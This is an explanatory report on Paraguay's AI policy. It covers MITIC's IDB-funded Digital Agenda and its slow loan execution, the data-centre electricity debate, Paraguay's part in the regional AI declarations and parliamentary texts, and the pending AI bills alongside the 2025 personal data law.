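# AI policy in Paraguay: the digital agenda, the bills in Congress and the regional declarations

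## The technology ministry and its digital agenda, 2018 to 2026

Paraguay's AI policy so far consists of a technology ministry, a foreign loan for putting government services online, several bills in Congress and participation in Latin America's ministerial meetings on AI. As of December 2026, the country has no AI law and no known national AI strategy, meaning a government document that sets goals, responsibilities and usually funding for the field. Most of the state's work relevant to AI happens within a digitisation programme that predates the current interest in AI.

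Paraguay is a landlocked country of between six and seven million people, bordered by Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil. The World Bank classes it as upper-middle-income. Two very large dams, Itaipú on the Brazilian border and Yacyretá on the Argentine one, produce far more electricity than Paraguayans have historically used, and for decades the country has sold much of its half of the output to Brazil and Argentina. Paraguay is a presidential republic whose Congress consists of a 45-member Senate and an 80-member Chamber of Deputies. Congress must approve foreign loans as well as laws.

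### A ministry with two jobs

Law 6207/2018, in force since October 2018, created the Ministry of Information and Communication Technologies (MITIC, by its Spanish initials). The ministry took over the work of two secretariats, SENATICs, which had handled information technology, and SICOM, which had handled government communication. Its objectives still reflect both roles. MITIC's accountability report for 2025, the *Memoria Anual de Rendición de Cuentas*, lists ten strategic objectives, of which four concern public communication, including the state's own media, and none mentions AI.

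MITIC ties its work to the National Development Plan 2030, which has sixteen objectives under four axes: people and society; infrastructure, innovation and competitiveness; environment and energy; and institutions, security and international standing. None of the objectives mentions AI, though several could accommodate it, such as the one to strengthen science, technology and innovation. The ministry also has a National ICT Plan for 2022–2030, but whether it commits the state to anything specific on AI is unconfirmed.

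One of MITIC's administrative powers may matter more for AI than its objectives. Under the decree that regulates the 2025 budget, executive branch agencies and majority state-owned companies need the ministry's authorisation before they start buying computer equipment, software or networks. MITIC handled more than 700 such requests in 2025. A public body that wanted to buy an AI system would presumably need the same authorisation, so the ministry already holds something like a veto over AI in the public sector. However, the ministry describes no separate test for AI in that procedure.

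Cybersecurity is the one related field in which Paraguay does have a national strategy. Decree 3900 made the National Cybersecurity Strategy 2025–2028 official, with support from the Organization of American States' committee against terrorism. The ministry's CERT-PY, the national team that responds to computer attacks, dealt with 2,610 reported incidents in 2025. The ministry has also started a round-the-clock monitoring centre for government networks, which is still a pilot with five participating agencies.

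### What the Digital Agenda buys

The Digital Agenda is MITIC's programme for connectivity, online government and the digital economy. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) finances it with a US$130 million loan. Chamorro (2026) reported in *La digitalización del Estado avanza, pero todavía hay grandes proyectos pendientes*, an October 2026 article in the newspaper ABC Color, that the bank had approved the loan eight years earlier, when the ministry was created. The programme's four components are digital government; digital inclusion and the digital economy; infrastructure and connectivity; and institutional strengthening. A fifth budget line covers administration and audit.

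Citizens access online government services with an electronic identity. A person registers online, the system checks the details against state databases, and a single password then works for procedures and official documents across agencies. People created 318,281 of these identities in 2025, according to MITIC, and the single government portal issued 1,583,892 documents. The portal's mobile app also carries four documents that Paraguayans must have with them in the street or when driving: the identity card, the driving licence, the vehicle registration and the municipal vehicle permit. Police and other authorities have to accept the digital versions. Coverage is weakest for the municipal permit, because it depends on data from municipalities, and only 40 of more than 250 supplied it in 2025.

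The portal relies on a data exchange system that lets one agency query another's database. Twenty agencies supply data to the exchange and 54 use it. An official who needs a birth certificate can get it directly from the civil registry, so the citizen no longer has to bring a copy. Officials generated 727,269 documents this way in 2025. The ministry can audit every query, and citizens can ask who has looked at their data. This safeguard is of some importance because Paraguay's personal data protection law dates only from November 2025.

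The figures for the exchange's traffic in 2025 conflict. The annual report gives 89,757,892 queries, but a table of results that MITIC compiled for the same year gives 42,452,842, less than half as many. A different cut-off date or counting method might explain the discrepancy.

The state cloud, Nube PY, hosts systems for 68 public bodies on some 1,100 virtual machines. It expanded by more than 50% in 2025. Physical connectivity grew more slowly. Paraguay had 427 free public Wi-Fi points at the end of both 2024 and 2025, and its target for 2026–2027 is 537. By December 2025, 18 of a first batch of 100 satellite connections, meant mainly for the remote Chaco region, were working. MITIC also runs a school network with money from a separate education fund. All 1,538 schools in its share of that project now have internal wiring, and 525 of them also have internet service.

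The largest visible item is the Digital District, a planned technology park. In 2025 the ministry signed the contracts for its design and construction and hired an engineer to supervise the work. MITIC lists the goal of a finished park as 35% complete, but the only result it records beside that figure is the order for the contractor to proceed, so the 35% is very unlikely to measure construction. An online version of the district, a platform to bring together start-ups, companies, universities and agencies, had reached 90%.

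*Agenda digital sin brújula*, an undated opinion column in 5Días, argues that measuring progress by 1.5 million electronic identities, 480 online procedures and 400 Wi-Fi points confuses outputs with results. A count of identities shows that people signed up, but not whether they waited less, paid less or got a better service. MITIC ran satisfaction surveys throughout 2025, but its annual account of them describes their purpose and omits the scores.

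### Ninety-six per cent committed, thirty-four per cent executed

The output figures also don't show how little of the loan Paraguay has used. In *Paraguay tiene la energía, pero no la IA*, published in ABC Color on 26 November 2026, Michelena (2026) reported that after seven years the programme had committed 96% of the US$130 million and executed 34%. (Chamorro's eight years run from the bank's approval. Michelena's seven probably start later, since Congress must approve a foreign loan before a ministry can draw on it.) In dollars, the programme has committed US$124.8 million and executed US$44.2 million. The remaining US$80.6 million of committed money has not yet turned into finished work or paid bills, and only US$5.2 million of the loan is uncommitted.

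The two percentages are compatible because they measure different stages of spending. In ordinary budget usage, a ministry commits money when it ties the sum to a contract or purchase, and executes it when it pays. A ministry that signs a US$20 million building contract, for example, commits the full sum at once but executes it only as it pays the contractor's invoices. The Digital District fits this pattern, as does Chamorro's observation that several of the programme's biggest investments had only recently entered implementation. That observation is the closest thing to an explanation of the gap. Neither the ministry nor the bank appears to have given an official reason for the delay.

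On a charitable reading, then, the big contracts came late and the spending will follow. The ministry's accounts for 2025 count against leaving it there, because in that year MITIC also fell far short of its own annual budget for the programme:

| Component | 2025 budget (US$) | Spent (US$) | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital government | 3,037,089 | 1,214,337 | 40% |
| Digital inclusion and economy | 5,016,399 | 862,207 | 17% |
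| Infrastructure and connectivity | 5,478,482 | 1,685,458 | 31% |
| Institutional strengthening | 2,406,860 | 1,396,371 | 58% |
| Administration, monitoring and audit | 885,478 | 655,867 | 74% |
| Total | 16,824,308 | 5,814,240 | 34.6% |

The total of 34.6% is close to Michelena's 34% only by coincidence, since his figure covers the whole loan since it began and the ministry's covers a single year. Spending came closest to plan in the budget lines that pay for running the programme, which had 70 consultants at work at the end of 2025, and fell furthest behind in those that pay for things citizens might use. Institutional strengthening and administration together took 35% of the year's money. Some of this is to be expected in any slow programme, because salaries and audits must be paid for whether or not a tender succeeds, but it means that delays add to the cost.

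At the 2025 rate, Paraguay would take almost fifteen years to spend the remaining US$85.8 million. It would take less time if construction of the Digital District gets going, since one large building project can use more money in a year than dozens of small purchases.

Slow disbursement extends beyond MITIC. ABC Color's *Paraguay ejecutó solo 34,3% de préstamos bilaterales* (2026) used finance ministry figures to show that by May 2026 Paraguay had drawn US$206.6 million of the US$602.3 million it had contracted from foreign governments' lending institutions. Those loans do not include the IDB's, and a portfolio with many recent loans would show a low figure even without mismanagement. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that the problem lies in one ministry alone. The IDB has been more positive in public. Its impact report singled out Paraguay's progress in information technology,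 according to La Nación's *El BID destaca avances de Paraguay en agronegocios y tecnologías* (2026).

### The government's own AI projects

Almost none of the work described above depends on language models. The ministry's own AI work is small, and the clearest example is a chatbot for the AFD, the state development bank, which lends to the public through other financial institutions. MITIC reports that it developed and tested the chatbot in 2025 as one of its pilot innovation projects, and that it aims to extend it to other public bodies. It does not specify whether the chatbot uses a large language model or a menu of stock replies. The ministry says this was the last project it would develop under the pilot scheme, so any extension will need a different institutional arrangement. By then, a training programme for public-service innovators had also moved from MITIC to the national science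 council.

The ministry also fell short on advanced skills training, awarding none of the 1,000 information technology scholarships it had targeted for 2025. But 357 people graduated from an earlier round of intensive courses, and a new round, with 19 programmes, had reached preliminary applications.

Paraguay's other official AI projects involve Taiwan, with which it is one of the few countries to have formal diplomatic relations. The two governments are working on AI in health, and an investment in AI infrastructure was announced in connection with President Santiago Peña's visit to Taiwan in May 2026. Neither project has a confirmed contract, budget or working installation. The Paraguayan state already has an electronic health information system, which covered 1,188 health services by the end of 2025 and registered 16.9 million consultations that year. These records could one day support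 AI tools in public clinics if the data are clean enough.

### Cheap electricity as an opening

The more ambitious case for Paraguay in AI is based on electricity and has little to do with MITIC. Data centres that train and run AI models need enormous amounts of steady power, and Paraguay has surplus hydroelectricity, so proponents argue that it should sell computing rather than export raw energy to its neighbours. Peña made this argument in his annual address to Congress on 1 July 2026. Bogarín (2026) reported in *Peña ensalza acuerdo para Yguazú Digital, pero “olvida” crisis en ANDE* that Peña built the energy part of the speech around AI's potential and the Itaipú negotiations, and praised an agreement for the Yguazú Digital project. He did not mention a tariff dispute between his cabinet and ANDE, the state electricity company, which had put a US$650 million investment at imminent risk.

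Four months later, on 2 November, Ruiz Díaz (2026) reported in *Paraguay se enchufa a la carrera de la IA* that ANDE had signed its first large contract with an AI data centre. It is unconfirmed whether this was the endangered investment or a different one, and the contract only promises power to a building that has yet to be equipped. Ruiz Díaz wrote that countries that have already been through this faced questions about what tariff to charge, how much water the cooling takes, and who ends up paying.

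The tariff that data centres should pay depends on whether Paraguay has a true surplus of electricity. While it does, the country comes out ahead if a data centre pays more than the neighbours would, plus the cost of the lines that serve it. Once homes and factories want the same electricity, the data centre competes with industries that may employ far more people per megawatt, and ANDE has to build new capacity. Chamorro (2026), in *Paraguay, entre vender energía y exportar capacidad de cómputo*, describes a country moving towards that second situation, with rising domestic demand, a constrained electricity system and unused industrial potential. The opportunity to supply data centres from the surplus is real but temporary, and nobody has established with any confidence when it will end.

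A foreign company can run its AI models beside a Paraguayan dam for foreign customers without changing how the public administration in Asunción works. To gain more than rent and tariffs from hosting AI, Paraguay would need trained people, local firms and agencies able to use the computing power, which is roughly what the Digital Agenda was supposed to help supply.

### Who runs the ministry

That work now falls to a ministry whose leadership is mostly new. On 7 October 2026 Peña replaced both of MITIC's vice-ministers but kept the minister, Gustavo Villate. Peña wanted to communicate the government's record more aggressively, according to Última Hora's *Peña cambia a los dos viceministros del Mitic* (2026). Juan Pablo Cosp Bareiro replaced Klaus Pistilli as vice-minister for technology, and Enrique Biedermann Smith replaced Alejandra Duarte in the communication post.

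Villate stayed in office for another month. Congress impeached and removed Peña over his alleged links to Ueno Bank, which the central bank had put into resolution for lack of solvency. Pedro Alliana assumed the presidency on 6 November, and Telecompaper's *Cosp Bareiro named interim head of Paraguay's ICT ministry* confirms the date. Alliana dismissed Villate on 9 November. Última Hora's *Alliana destituye a Villate del Mitic y nombra a un interino* (2026) described Villate as a key figure in Peña's government who had drawn criticism over a disinformation campaign against opponents and critical journalists. The controversy arose from the ministry's communication work, but the dismissal also removed the minister in charge of its technology work.

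Cosp became interim minister the same day, after barely a month as vice-minister. La Nación's *Alliana mueve más piezas dentro del gabinete y designa a nuevos titulares* (2026) reported the appointment and Alliana's request that all ministers place their posts at his disposal. When Michelena called MITIC "sin cabeza" (headless) on 26 November, it therefore already had an interim minister but no permanent one. The appointments of 20 November, covered in La Nación's *Alliana realiza más cambios en su gabinete y otras instituciones* (2026), did not include the ministry. Última Hora's *Alliana mueve piezas del Gabinete, pero mantiene parte del equipo de Peña* (2026) also omits MITIC from its list of ministries whose heads Alliana had confirmed by 5 December. Cosp is therefore the ministry's last known head, on an interim basis. The ministry has yet to deliver the cables, software and technology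 park for which some US$80 million has been committed.

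## Paraguay at the regional AI summits: Santiago 2023, Montevideo 2024 and after

Paraguay has taken part in a series of ministerial summits at which Latin American and Caribbean governments adopt common texts on AI. The first took place in Santiago, Chile, on 23 and 24 October 2023. Chile's science ministry convened it with UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture) and CAF (the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean).

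Chile had recently come first in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), a yearly score from Chile's AI centre CENIA and the UN's regional economic commission, ECLAC. La Región Hoy presented the forum as a way to strengthen that lead. It also said UNESCO wanted governments to move faster on AI governance and go beyond voluntary commitments. The summits' declarations have nonetheless been voluntary. Ministers or their delegates approve them, no national parliament has to vote on them, and governments that ignore them face no penalty.

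### What the ministers agreed in Santiago

The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) of the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe starts from UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the agency's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The ministers affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline, and warned that AI without safeguards can reinforce discrimination and widen the gaps between countries. They wanted the region's people to take part in research and development, not just supply raw data and low-value labelling work. They also said companies should look for the harm their systems do and repair it, subject to each country's laws.

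Most of the eleven proclamations contain no commitments. The ministers considered it essential to attract investment, positive to improve the quality of training data and advisable to share computing power. The first proclamation is closer to a demand, although it has no deadline. In it, the ministers held that AI's risks and opportunities require states to promote national policies, plans and strategies.

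The signatories agreed to start analysing whether they need new AI laws, to take UNESCO's principles and assessment tools into account when making policy, and to involve outside groups in that work. Each also promised to name a focal point, an official to represent the country in a new regional working group. Only this last promise would be easy to check. A short internal memo might count as an analysis of the need for AI laws, and a government that concluded it needed none would still have kept its promise.

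The working group was meant as a step towards an intergovernmental AI council for the region. The ministers chose Chile to lead it and asked for a meeting in the first half of 2024. (ECLAC's digital conference adopted a separate text with the same short name, CEPAL's *Declaración de Santiago* (2024), in November of the following year.)

### From Cartagena to Santo Domingo

Colombia hosted a summit in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024, partly to prepare a regional contribution to the Global Digital Compact, which the UN was to adopt that September. In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) of the Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe, governments agreed to encourage exchanges of knowledge, computing capacity and good practice, within the limits of their own laws. More specifically, they agreed to promote exchanges of good practice on building advanced AI models in Spanish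 and Portuguese from data that reflect the region's cultures, but no government promised to build or pay for a model.

Uruguay hosted the Second Ministerial and High-Level Authorities Summit on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the successor to the Santiago summit, on 3 and 4 October 2024. Its main addition was a roadmap with five priority areas: rules and institutions for AI, skills and jobs, safeguards for vulnerable groups, the environment (including climate change), and infrastructure. In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), the ministers put the working group in charge of carrying out the roadmap, passed the group's leadership from Chile to Uruguay and made the summit annual. UNESCO and CAF offered technical and financial help.

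Nearly all of these tasks fall on the working group and its two sponsors. The ministers called the roadmap's priorities guidelines and stressed each country's power to set policy according to its own interests and circumstances. A government could therefore approve the whole text without changing its domestic policy. The intergovernmental council, which had been the working group's purpose in Santiago, does not appear in the Montevideo text.

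The summits were meant to be annual, but the third met in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026, more than twenty months after the second. According to the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI policy database, the ministers approved a new roadmap for 2026–2027, which covers the same five areas and is to be implemented within twelve months. The planned products are more concrete than before and include a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI, a playbook for rapid responses, an open online course and a regional standard for data infrastructure. The ministers again declared the summits annual. Uruguay's official authorisation for its delegate (Presidencia de Uruguay, 2026) provided for the Dominican Republic to take over leadership of the working group.

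### Whether Paraguay signed

The evidence that Paraguay signed is strongest for the Santiago declaration. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence*, from the Chilean government's investment agency, names Paraguay among twenty countries that signed. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) lists the same twenty. Both lists probably come from one government announcement, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation, but a host government is a good source on who signed its own declaration. Who represented Paraguay is unconfirmed, and there is no known Paraguayan reservation.

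The Cartagena declaration opens by naming seventeen countries whose ministers or senior officials attended, including Paraguay, and later refers to "signing countries". The OECD's database entry *Declaración de Montevideo* describes the Cartagena text as signed by authorities from seventeen countries. That figure may be a count of signatures, or it may only repeat the number of countries that attended. Without a signature page, Paraguay's signature is reported but unconfirmed. The only known reservation came from Cuba, which objected to a paragraph thanking organisations that not every country in the region belongs to.

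*Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe por la Inteligencia Artificial*, the Cartagena agenda from Colombia's technology ministry (MinTIC), set aside fifteen minutes on the second morning for adopting the declaration. It also lists Federico Mora, a vice-minister in Paraguay's education ministry, as a panel speaker. Mora may have been Paraguay's senior delegate, but the agenda doesn't show who signed the declaration, or whether anyone did.

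The evidence for Montevideo is weaker still. The OECD lists Paraguay among fifteen countries at the summit, while Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) put the number of participants at twenty. The declaration is made on behalf of the countries present but does not name them. Paraguay attended and may well have joined in a collective approval, but no signature is confirmed, and no Paraguayan representative or separate statement is known.

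SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) reported that more than twenty countries took part in the Santo Domingo summit. Paraguay's participation is unconfirmed.

### The regional parliaments

Legislators have also produced AI texts, which are closer in form to a law. Paraguay belongs to the South American trade bloc Mercosur, whose parliament, Parlasur, issued Recommendation 03/2026, *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), on 27 April 2026. The recommendation is addressed to the bloc's governing body, the Common Market Council, and offers member states guidelines for their own legislation.

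Its ten articles cover far more practical ground than the ministers' declarations. Each state would choose an authority with power to set rules for AI. States and developers would monitor AI systems throughout their life cycle, in proportion to the risk. Humans would make the final decisions on medical diagnoses and treatments, and governments would help retrain workers whose jobs are threatened by automation. The drafting is loose in places. One clause provides for an authority to supervise AI in Mercosur, but the next has each country designate its own, so it's unclear whether the bloc would have one regulator or several.

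Rodrigo Gamarra, a Paraguayan deputy from the governing Colorado Party, signed the recommendation as Parlasur's president, and Parlasur (2026) lists him as president for Paraguay in its magazine. A presiding officer signs what the assembly has passed, so his signature doesn't establish that he wrote the text or how the Paraguayan delegation voted. The recommendation doesn't bind Paraguay's government, because Parlasur can recommend measures to the Council but can't legislate for the member states. Five weeks later, Parlasur was due to meet in Asunción to discuss its powers within Mercosur, according to Cámara de Diputados de Paraguay (2026), the lower house's news service. It is unconfirmed whether the Council has acted on the recommendation.

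The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, or Parlatino, consists of delegations from national parliaments and is based in Panama City. It writes model laws, which have no force in a country until its legislature passes them. One of its committees met in Montevideo in September 2023, a month before the Santiago summit, and decided unanimously to draft a model law on AI. Parlatino had concluded from earlier work on "neurorights" (protections for mental privacy and freedom of thought) that AI was one of the main threats to these rights.

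Parlatino's *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial para América Latina y el Caribe* (2024) contains about nine pages of legal provisions, which follow a longer discussion of what intelligence is and of AI ethics. Parlasur drew on the model law for its list of ethical problems: biased training data, opaque decisions, misuse of personal data, lost jobs and uncertain liability. The liability question is whether the manufacturer, the software developer or the owner is responsible for an accident caused by a self-driving car.

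Parlatino thanked nine people for their work on the model law, including UNESCO staff and legislators from Cuba and Uruguay, but no Paraguayan legislator. Two Paraguayan deputies were in Montevideo that week for a world summit of parliamentary "committees of the future", according to Cámara de Diputados de Paraguay (2023). It is unconfirmed whether they attended the committee meeting that ordered the draft.

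Paraguayans were more clearly present when Parlatino presented the result at a conference in Panama in July 2024. The programme in one deputy's travel report (Cámara de Diputados de Paraguay, 2024) includes a session on the model law. The deputies Leonardo Saiz and Bettina Aguilera also reported on the conference. The participants issued a joint text, Parlatino's *Declaración sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), which invokes human rights and the UN's development goals.

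Six Paraguayan deputies then attended the assembly of December 2024, whose minutes are in Parlatino's *XXXVIII Asamblea Ordinaria del Parlamento Latinoamericano y Caribeño* (2024). The agenda included model laws but not their titles, and it is unconfirmed whether the assembly voted on the AI text. One of the six, Carlos Núñez Salinas, was Parlatino's alternate president, and he still held the post in March 2026, according to Parlatino's *XXXIX Asamblea Ordinaria del Parlamento Latinoamericano y Caribeño* (2026). In that role he also attended a conference in St Petersburg on terrorist uses of AI. He later told the Cámara de Diputados de Paraguay that he had argued for regulation and was worried about Paraguay's exposure to the threat.

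### What the declarations are worth

Supporters of such texts can point to the spread of common standards and wording. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a country study of preparedness for ethical AI, is in use in fourteen Latin American countries, according to ILIA's *RAM Methodology*. The ministers recommended it in all three declarations from 2023 and 2024. All ten ethical principles in the Parlasur recommendation, from proportionality to human oversight, also appear in the Santiago Declaration. A civil society position paper, Globethics (2026), treats the declarations of Santiago, Montevideo and Santo Domingo as a solid foundation for further work.

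The summits themselves are harder to credit with the shared wording. Parlasur took its principles from the UNESCO Recommendation and did not mention Santiago, so the wording would probably have reached Mercosur without any ministerial summit. That wording hasn't led to a common policy either. A review of thirteen countries, including Paraguay, found no single regional position on AI regulation, with each country developing its own (IT en Línea, 2025).

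Access to expertise is, to my mind, a better argument for a country like Paraguay.

MITIC's own AI work amounts to little more than a chatbot, so the ministry can't easily design an assessment method or follow every international negotiation by itself. Through the working group, it can use UNESCO's methods and CAF's advice, and consult officials in Chile or Uruguay who have already faced the same questions. Some of this help has reached Paraguayan legislators. Aguilera's report on the Panama conference (Cámara de Diputados de Paraguay, 2024) describes CAF's practical guide to designing AI policy, which the ministers in Montevideo had also praised. But officials take such knowledge with them when they leave, and MITIC lost its minister and both vice-ministers in the autumn of 2026.

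A common regional position also has some value for Paraguay, and it matters more to Paraguay than to Brazil, which can get a hearing alone. Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay, told SciDev.Net that regional agreements are fundamental because AI is a geopolitical issue. He regretted that the Santo Domingo agreement left out the word "sovereignty". The Montevideo ministers had mentioned digital sovereignty.

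The case against the declarations is that governments can sign them at almost no cost. Uruguay authorised US$279.45 in daily allowances and US$14 for insurance for its delegate to Santo Domingo, with the organisers paying for the flight and hotel. Because signing costs so little, a signature is very weak evidence of a government's intentions. It can still improve a country's standing in an index. Paraguay's score for international engagement rose from 0 to 50 in ILIA's *Ficha Paraguay* (2024). Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's AI ethics work in Latin America, told SciDev.Net that what counts is how many countries turn the commitments into concrete policies, not how many documents they produce.

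The UNESCO readiness study, which MITIC and the national science council requested in 2024, comes closest to a result of the declarations in Paraguay. Santiago may have prompted the request, since its signatories had agreed a few months earlier to take the study's method into account, but there is no direct evidence that it did. TEDIC, the Paraguayan digital rights organisation that led the research, connects the study to the UNESCO Recommendation of 2021 and not to any summit. No other act of the Paraguayan government can be traced to the declarations with any confidence, and the national strategy that the ministers called for in 2023 has yet to appear.

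## The AI bills in Congress, 2023 to 2026

Paraguay's Congress has discussed AI since at least the first half of 2024, and legislators have filed at least two bills that cover the technology in general. Neither has become law, and no AI bill from 2023 is known. Congress has meanwhile passed a personal data law that will apply to many AI systems, though it is not specifically about AI.

### How a bill becomes law

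A bill can start in either chamber. Committees study it and issue opinions. The whole chamber then votes, first on the bill in general and then article by article. The other chamber repeats the process. If it changes the text, the bill goes back to the first chamber for a vote on the changes. The president then signs or vetoes the bill. If the president does neither within a set period (twenty working days for a bill of more than twenty articles), the bill counts as approved. An absolute majority in both chambers can override a veto.

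The second chamber also has a deadline of three months, not counting the summer recess, to act on a bill that the first chamber has passed. If it fails to act, the constitution treats the bill as approved, which Congress calls *sanción ficta* or *sanción automática*. The lower house prints the deadline on its agenda. For example, the Cámara de Diputados' *Orden del Día* (2025) for 19 August lists a deadline of 6 November for a budget amendment from the Senate.

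No such deadline applies in the chamber where a bill starts, so a bill can wait there for years without anyone having to vote against it. Bills can also bypass the committees, and in July 2026 legislators postponed a proposal to stop this, according to Última Hora's *Postergan proyecto que busca frenar el puenteo a comisiones* (2026).

### The Senate hearing of 2024

Senators José Oviedo and Yolanda Paredes led a public hearing on AI on or before 21 May 2024. BNamericas' *Paraguay kicks off AI regulation debate with focus on data protection, sovereignty* reported that the Senate approved a working group to examine AI projects, study the experience of neighbouring countries and do preparatory work for bills. The group's membership, any report it produced and any link between its work and the bills that followed are unconfirmed.

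Juan Ardissone, then a deputy minister at MITIC, told the hearing that existing technology could improve government projects, but that Paraguay needed its own tools to protect private data. Luis Benítez, from a recently founded Paraguayan AI society, said the country's infrastructure was private, and that a state serious about using AI in public institutions would need its own. Alejandrino Acuña, a director general at the education ministry, complained that foreign platforms used Paraguayans' data without regulation, and wanted policy to support producing technology as well as consuming it.

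These speakers were mostly asking for an industrial policy, which is difficult to provide through a regulatory law. Congress can require a bank to explain its decisions, but a state computing centre needs money and engineers every year. Participants in the hearing also made the more familiar demand that regulation protect personal data without hindering innovation.

### Two bills filed in 2025

The law firm Morrison Foerster lists two pending AI bills. D-2584139, which started in the Chamber of Deputies, would promote the use of AI for the country's economic and social development. S-2502197, which started in the Senate, would regulate and promote the creation, development, innovation and implementation of AI systems. The first two digits of a file number give the year, so both bills date from 2025.

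It is unconfirmed which came first, but the Senate's file numbers are a clue. The Cámara de Diputados' *Orden del Día* (2025) for 2 September lists a Senate bill about spectators at a motor rally, numbered S-2502216. Its automatic approval date is 12 September, so it must have reached the deputies around 12 June. If the Senate numbers its files in sequence, the AI bill was filed even earlier.

The deputies' bill is the better documented of the two. *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues, 2025) lists the bill's sponsors as Rocío Abed, Miguel del Puerto, Rodrigo Gamarra, Hugo Meza and Pilar Vázquez, all of the governing Colorado Party. Gamarra also signed Parlasur's AI recommendation in April 2026. The bill sets out general principles as the basis for a state policy on AI, and seeks to combine innovation with ethical responsibility and respect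 for human rights. According to Morrison Foerster, it also proposes a national governance framework and measures to encourage AI adoption.

The Paraguayan deputies' bill has a title nearly identical to that of Peru's Law 31814 of 2023, so its sponsors may well have used the Peruvian law as a model. Peru's law named an existing government office as the national AI authority. The government didn't issue detailed rules until September 2025, in a regulation with two risk categories, prohibited uses and high-risk uses. If the Paraguayan deputies copied the substance as well as the title, their bill would leave the hardest decisions to a later decree.

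The Senate bill appears to go further in protecting individuals. Morrison Foerster's summary mentions rights for people affected by AI systems and broader rules for how developers build AI and organisations use it. The bill's sponsors are unconfirmed. A proposal on the "development, implementation and responsible use" of AI systems may be the same bill, S-2502197, under a looser title, or it may be a third bill. The overlap in wording makes a single bill more likely, but no file number confirms it.

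On several points that would decide how strict either law is, the content of both bills is unconfirmed:

| | Deputies' bill D-2584139 | Senate bill S-2502197 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Promote AI for economic and social development | Regulate and promote AI systems |
| Protections | Principles on human rights, inclusion, privacy and transparency | Fundamental rights, privacy and security, plus rights for affected people |
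| Duties | Unconfirmed beyond general principles | Rules for development and use, details unconfirmed |
| Incentives | Measures to promote development and adoption, details unconfirmed | Promotion in the title, measures unconfirmed |
| Supervising authority | A national governance framework, responsible body unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Definition of AI, risk classes, prohibited uses, penalties | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

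The committees handling the bills and their latest entries in the legislative database are also unconfirmed. Under the three-month rule, if either bill had passed its first chamber in 2025, the second would have had to approve, change or reject it by the middle of 2026, or let it pass automatically. No such vote is known and no AI law exists, so both bills have probably not passed their first chamber.

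With UNESCO's support, the Supreme Court approved a policy that allows AI in the judicial system only as a support tool and leaves decisions to humans, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. The policy applies to the courts' own use of AI, not to companies or ministries.

### A loan refused by software

Suppose a woman applies for a loan through her bank's app. A model scores her application and the app refuses it within seconds, without giving a reason. She wants to know whether a person looked at her case, what data the bank used, why it refused her, and how to have the decision reviewed.

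The deputies' bill would establish transparency and privacy as principles. A bank customer could cite them in a complaint, but they would be of little use to her until a law or regulation says what the bank must disclose and who can order it to do so. A law that promotes AI can still contain such a duty. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues report that El Salvador's law has no risk classes or system of penalties, but requires that users be told when AI has influenced a decision and have a way to challenge it. It is unconfirmed whether the Paraguayan deputies included anything similar.

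She would have a stronger case under the Senate bill, since she is clearly a person affected by an AI system. What she could demand depends on which rights the bill contains. A right to an explanation would help her understand the refusal, and a right to human review might get it reversed. Enforcing either right would require a supervisor with enough staff to investigate banks. In Panama, critics objected to AI bills that would have public bodies certify systems in advance, whether or not those bodies had the technical capacity. Paraguay could easily make the same mistake.

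### Support and objections

Fernández de Córdova and colleagues come closest to giving a business view of the bills. Their review for the consultancy Niubox is aimed at business leaders as well as policymakers. They count 193 AI bills in thirteen countries between January 2021 and mid-September 2025, more than half of them mainly about controls and restrictions. Niubox's founder, Óscar Montezuma, calls this tendency "tecnopánico" (techno-panic) and argues that it could prevent AI from driving development in the region. By this standard, the deputies' bill is among the minority that business should welcome. No Paraguayan business association is known to have taken a position on either bill.

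MITIC's position on the two bills is also unconfirmed, and Ardissone's remarks predate both. By September 2025 the government was working on ways to bring AI into public policy and encourage private adoption, according to the same review. A law promoting AI would suit that work, though the government can write a strategy without one.

TEDIC has asked for more protection. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Paraguay* argues that responsible governance of the technology is urgent. Its evidence includes a state platform that uses automated processes to help people find jobs. TEDIC's *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, a contribution to a session of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, says the state introduced the platform without first analysing its effect on data protection. Users had no information about the algorithm's criteria. TEDIC's detailed view of either AI bill is unconfirmed,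 but the platform is a good argument against a law that only promotes adoption, because the Paraguayan state has already adopted automated systems without one.

### The law that passed

The personal data law took four and a half years to get through Congress. Drafting began in 2019, when the Chamber of Deputies' science and technology committee and the Personal Data Coalition, an alliance of civil society groups that includes TEDIC, brought together officials, companies and academics. According to TEDIC, they drew on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A group of deputies filed the bill on 5 May 2021 as D-2162170.

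The Chamber sent the bill to seven committees, ranging from foreign affairs to justice, and it came up repeatedly in the science and technology committee, according to TEDIC. The deputies approved it in general on 17 December 2024. Committees then worked through the articles and adopted technical recommendations from MITIC, which shortened the text. The version the Chamber approved on 27 May 2025 had 60 articles, down from the 85 the coalition had proposed.

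PPC Land's *Paraguay passes comprehensive data protection law as regulatory landscape evolves* (2025) was therefore premature, because the bill had only gone to the Senate on 5 June. But the Senate moved much faster than the deputies had, perhaps helped by the three-month deadline. Its science committee held a hearing on 4 July, and by 19 August the amended bill was back on the deputies' agenda. TEDIC (2026) refers to a later approval in the Senate, with the president's signature still pending in October. The later approval suggests that the deputies had rejected some of the senators' changes and returned the text for another vote.

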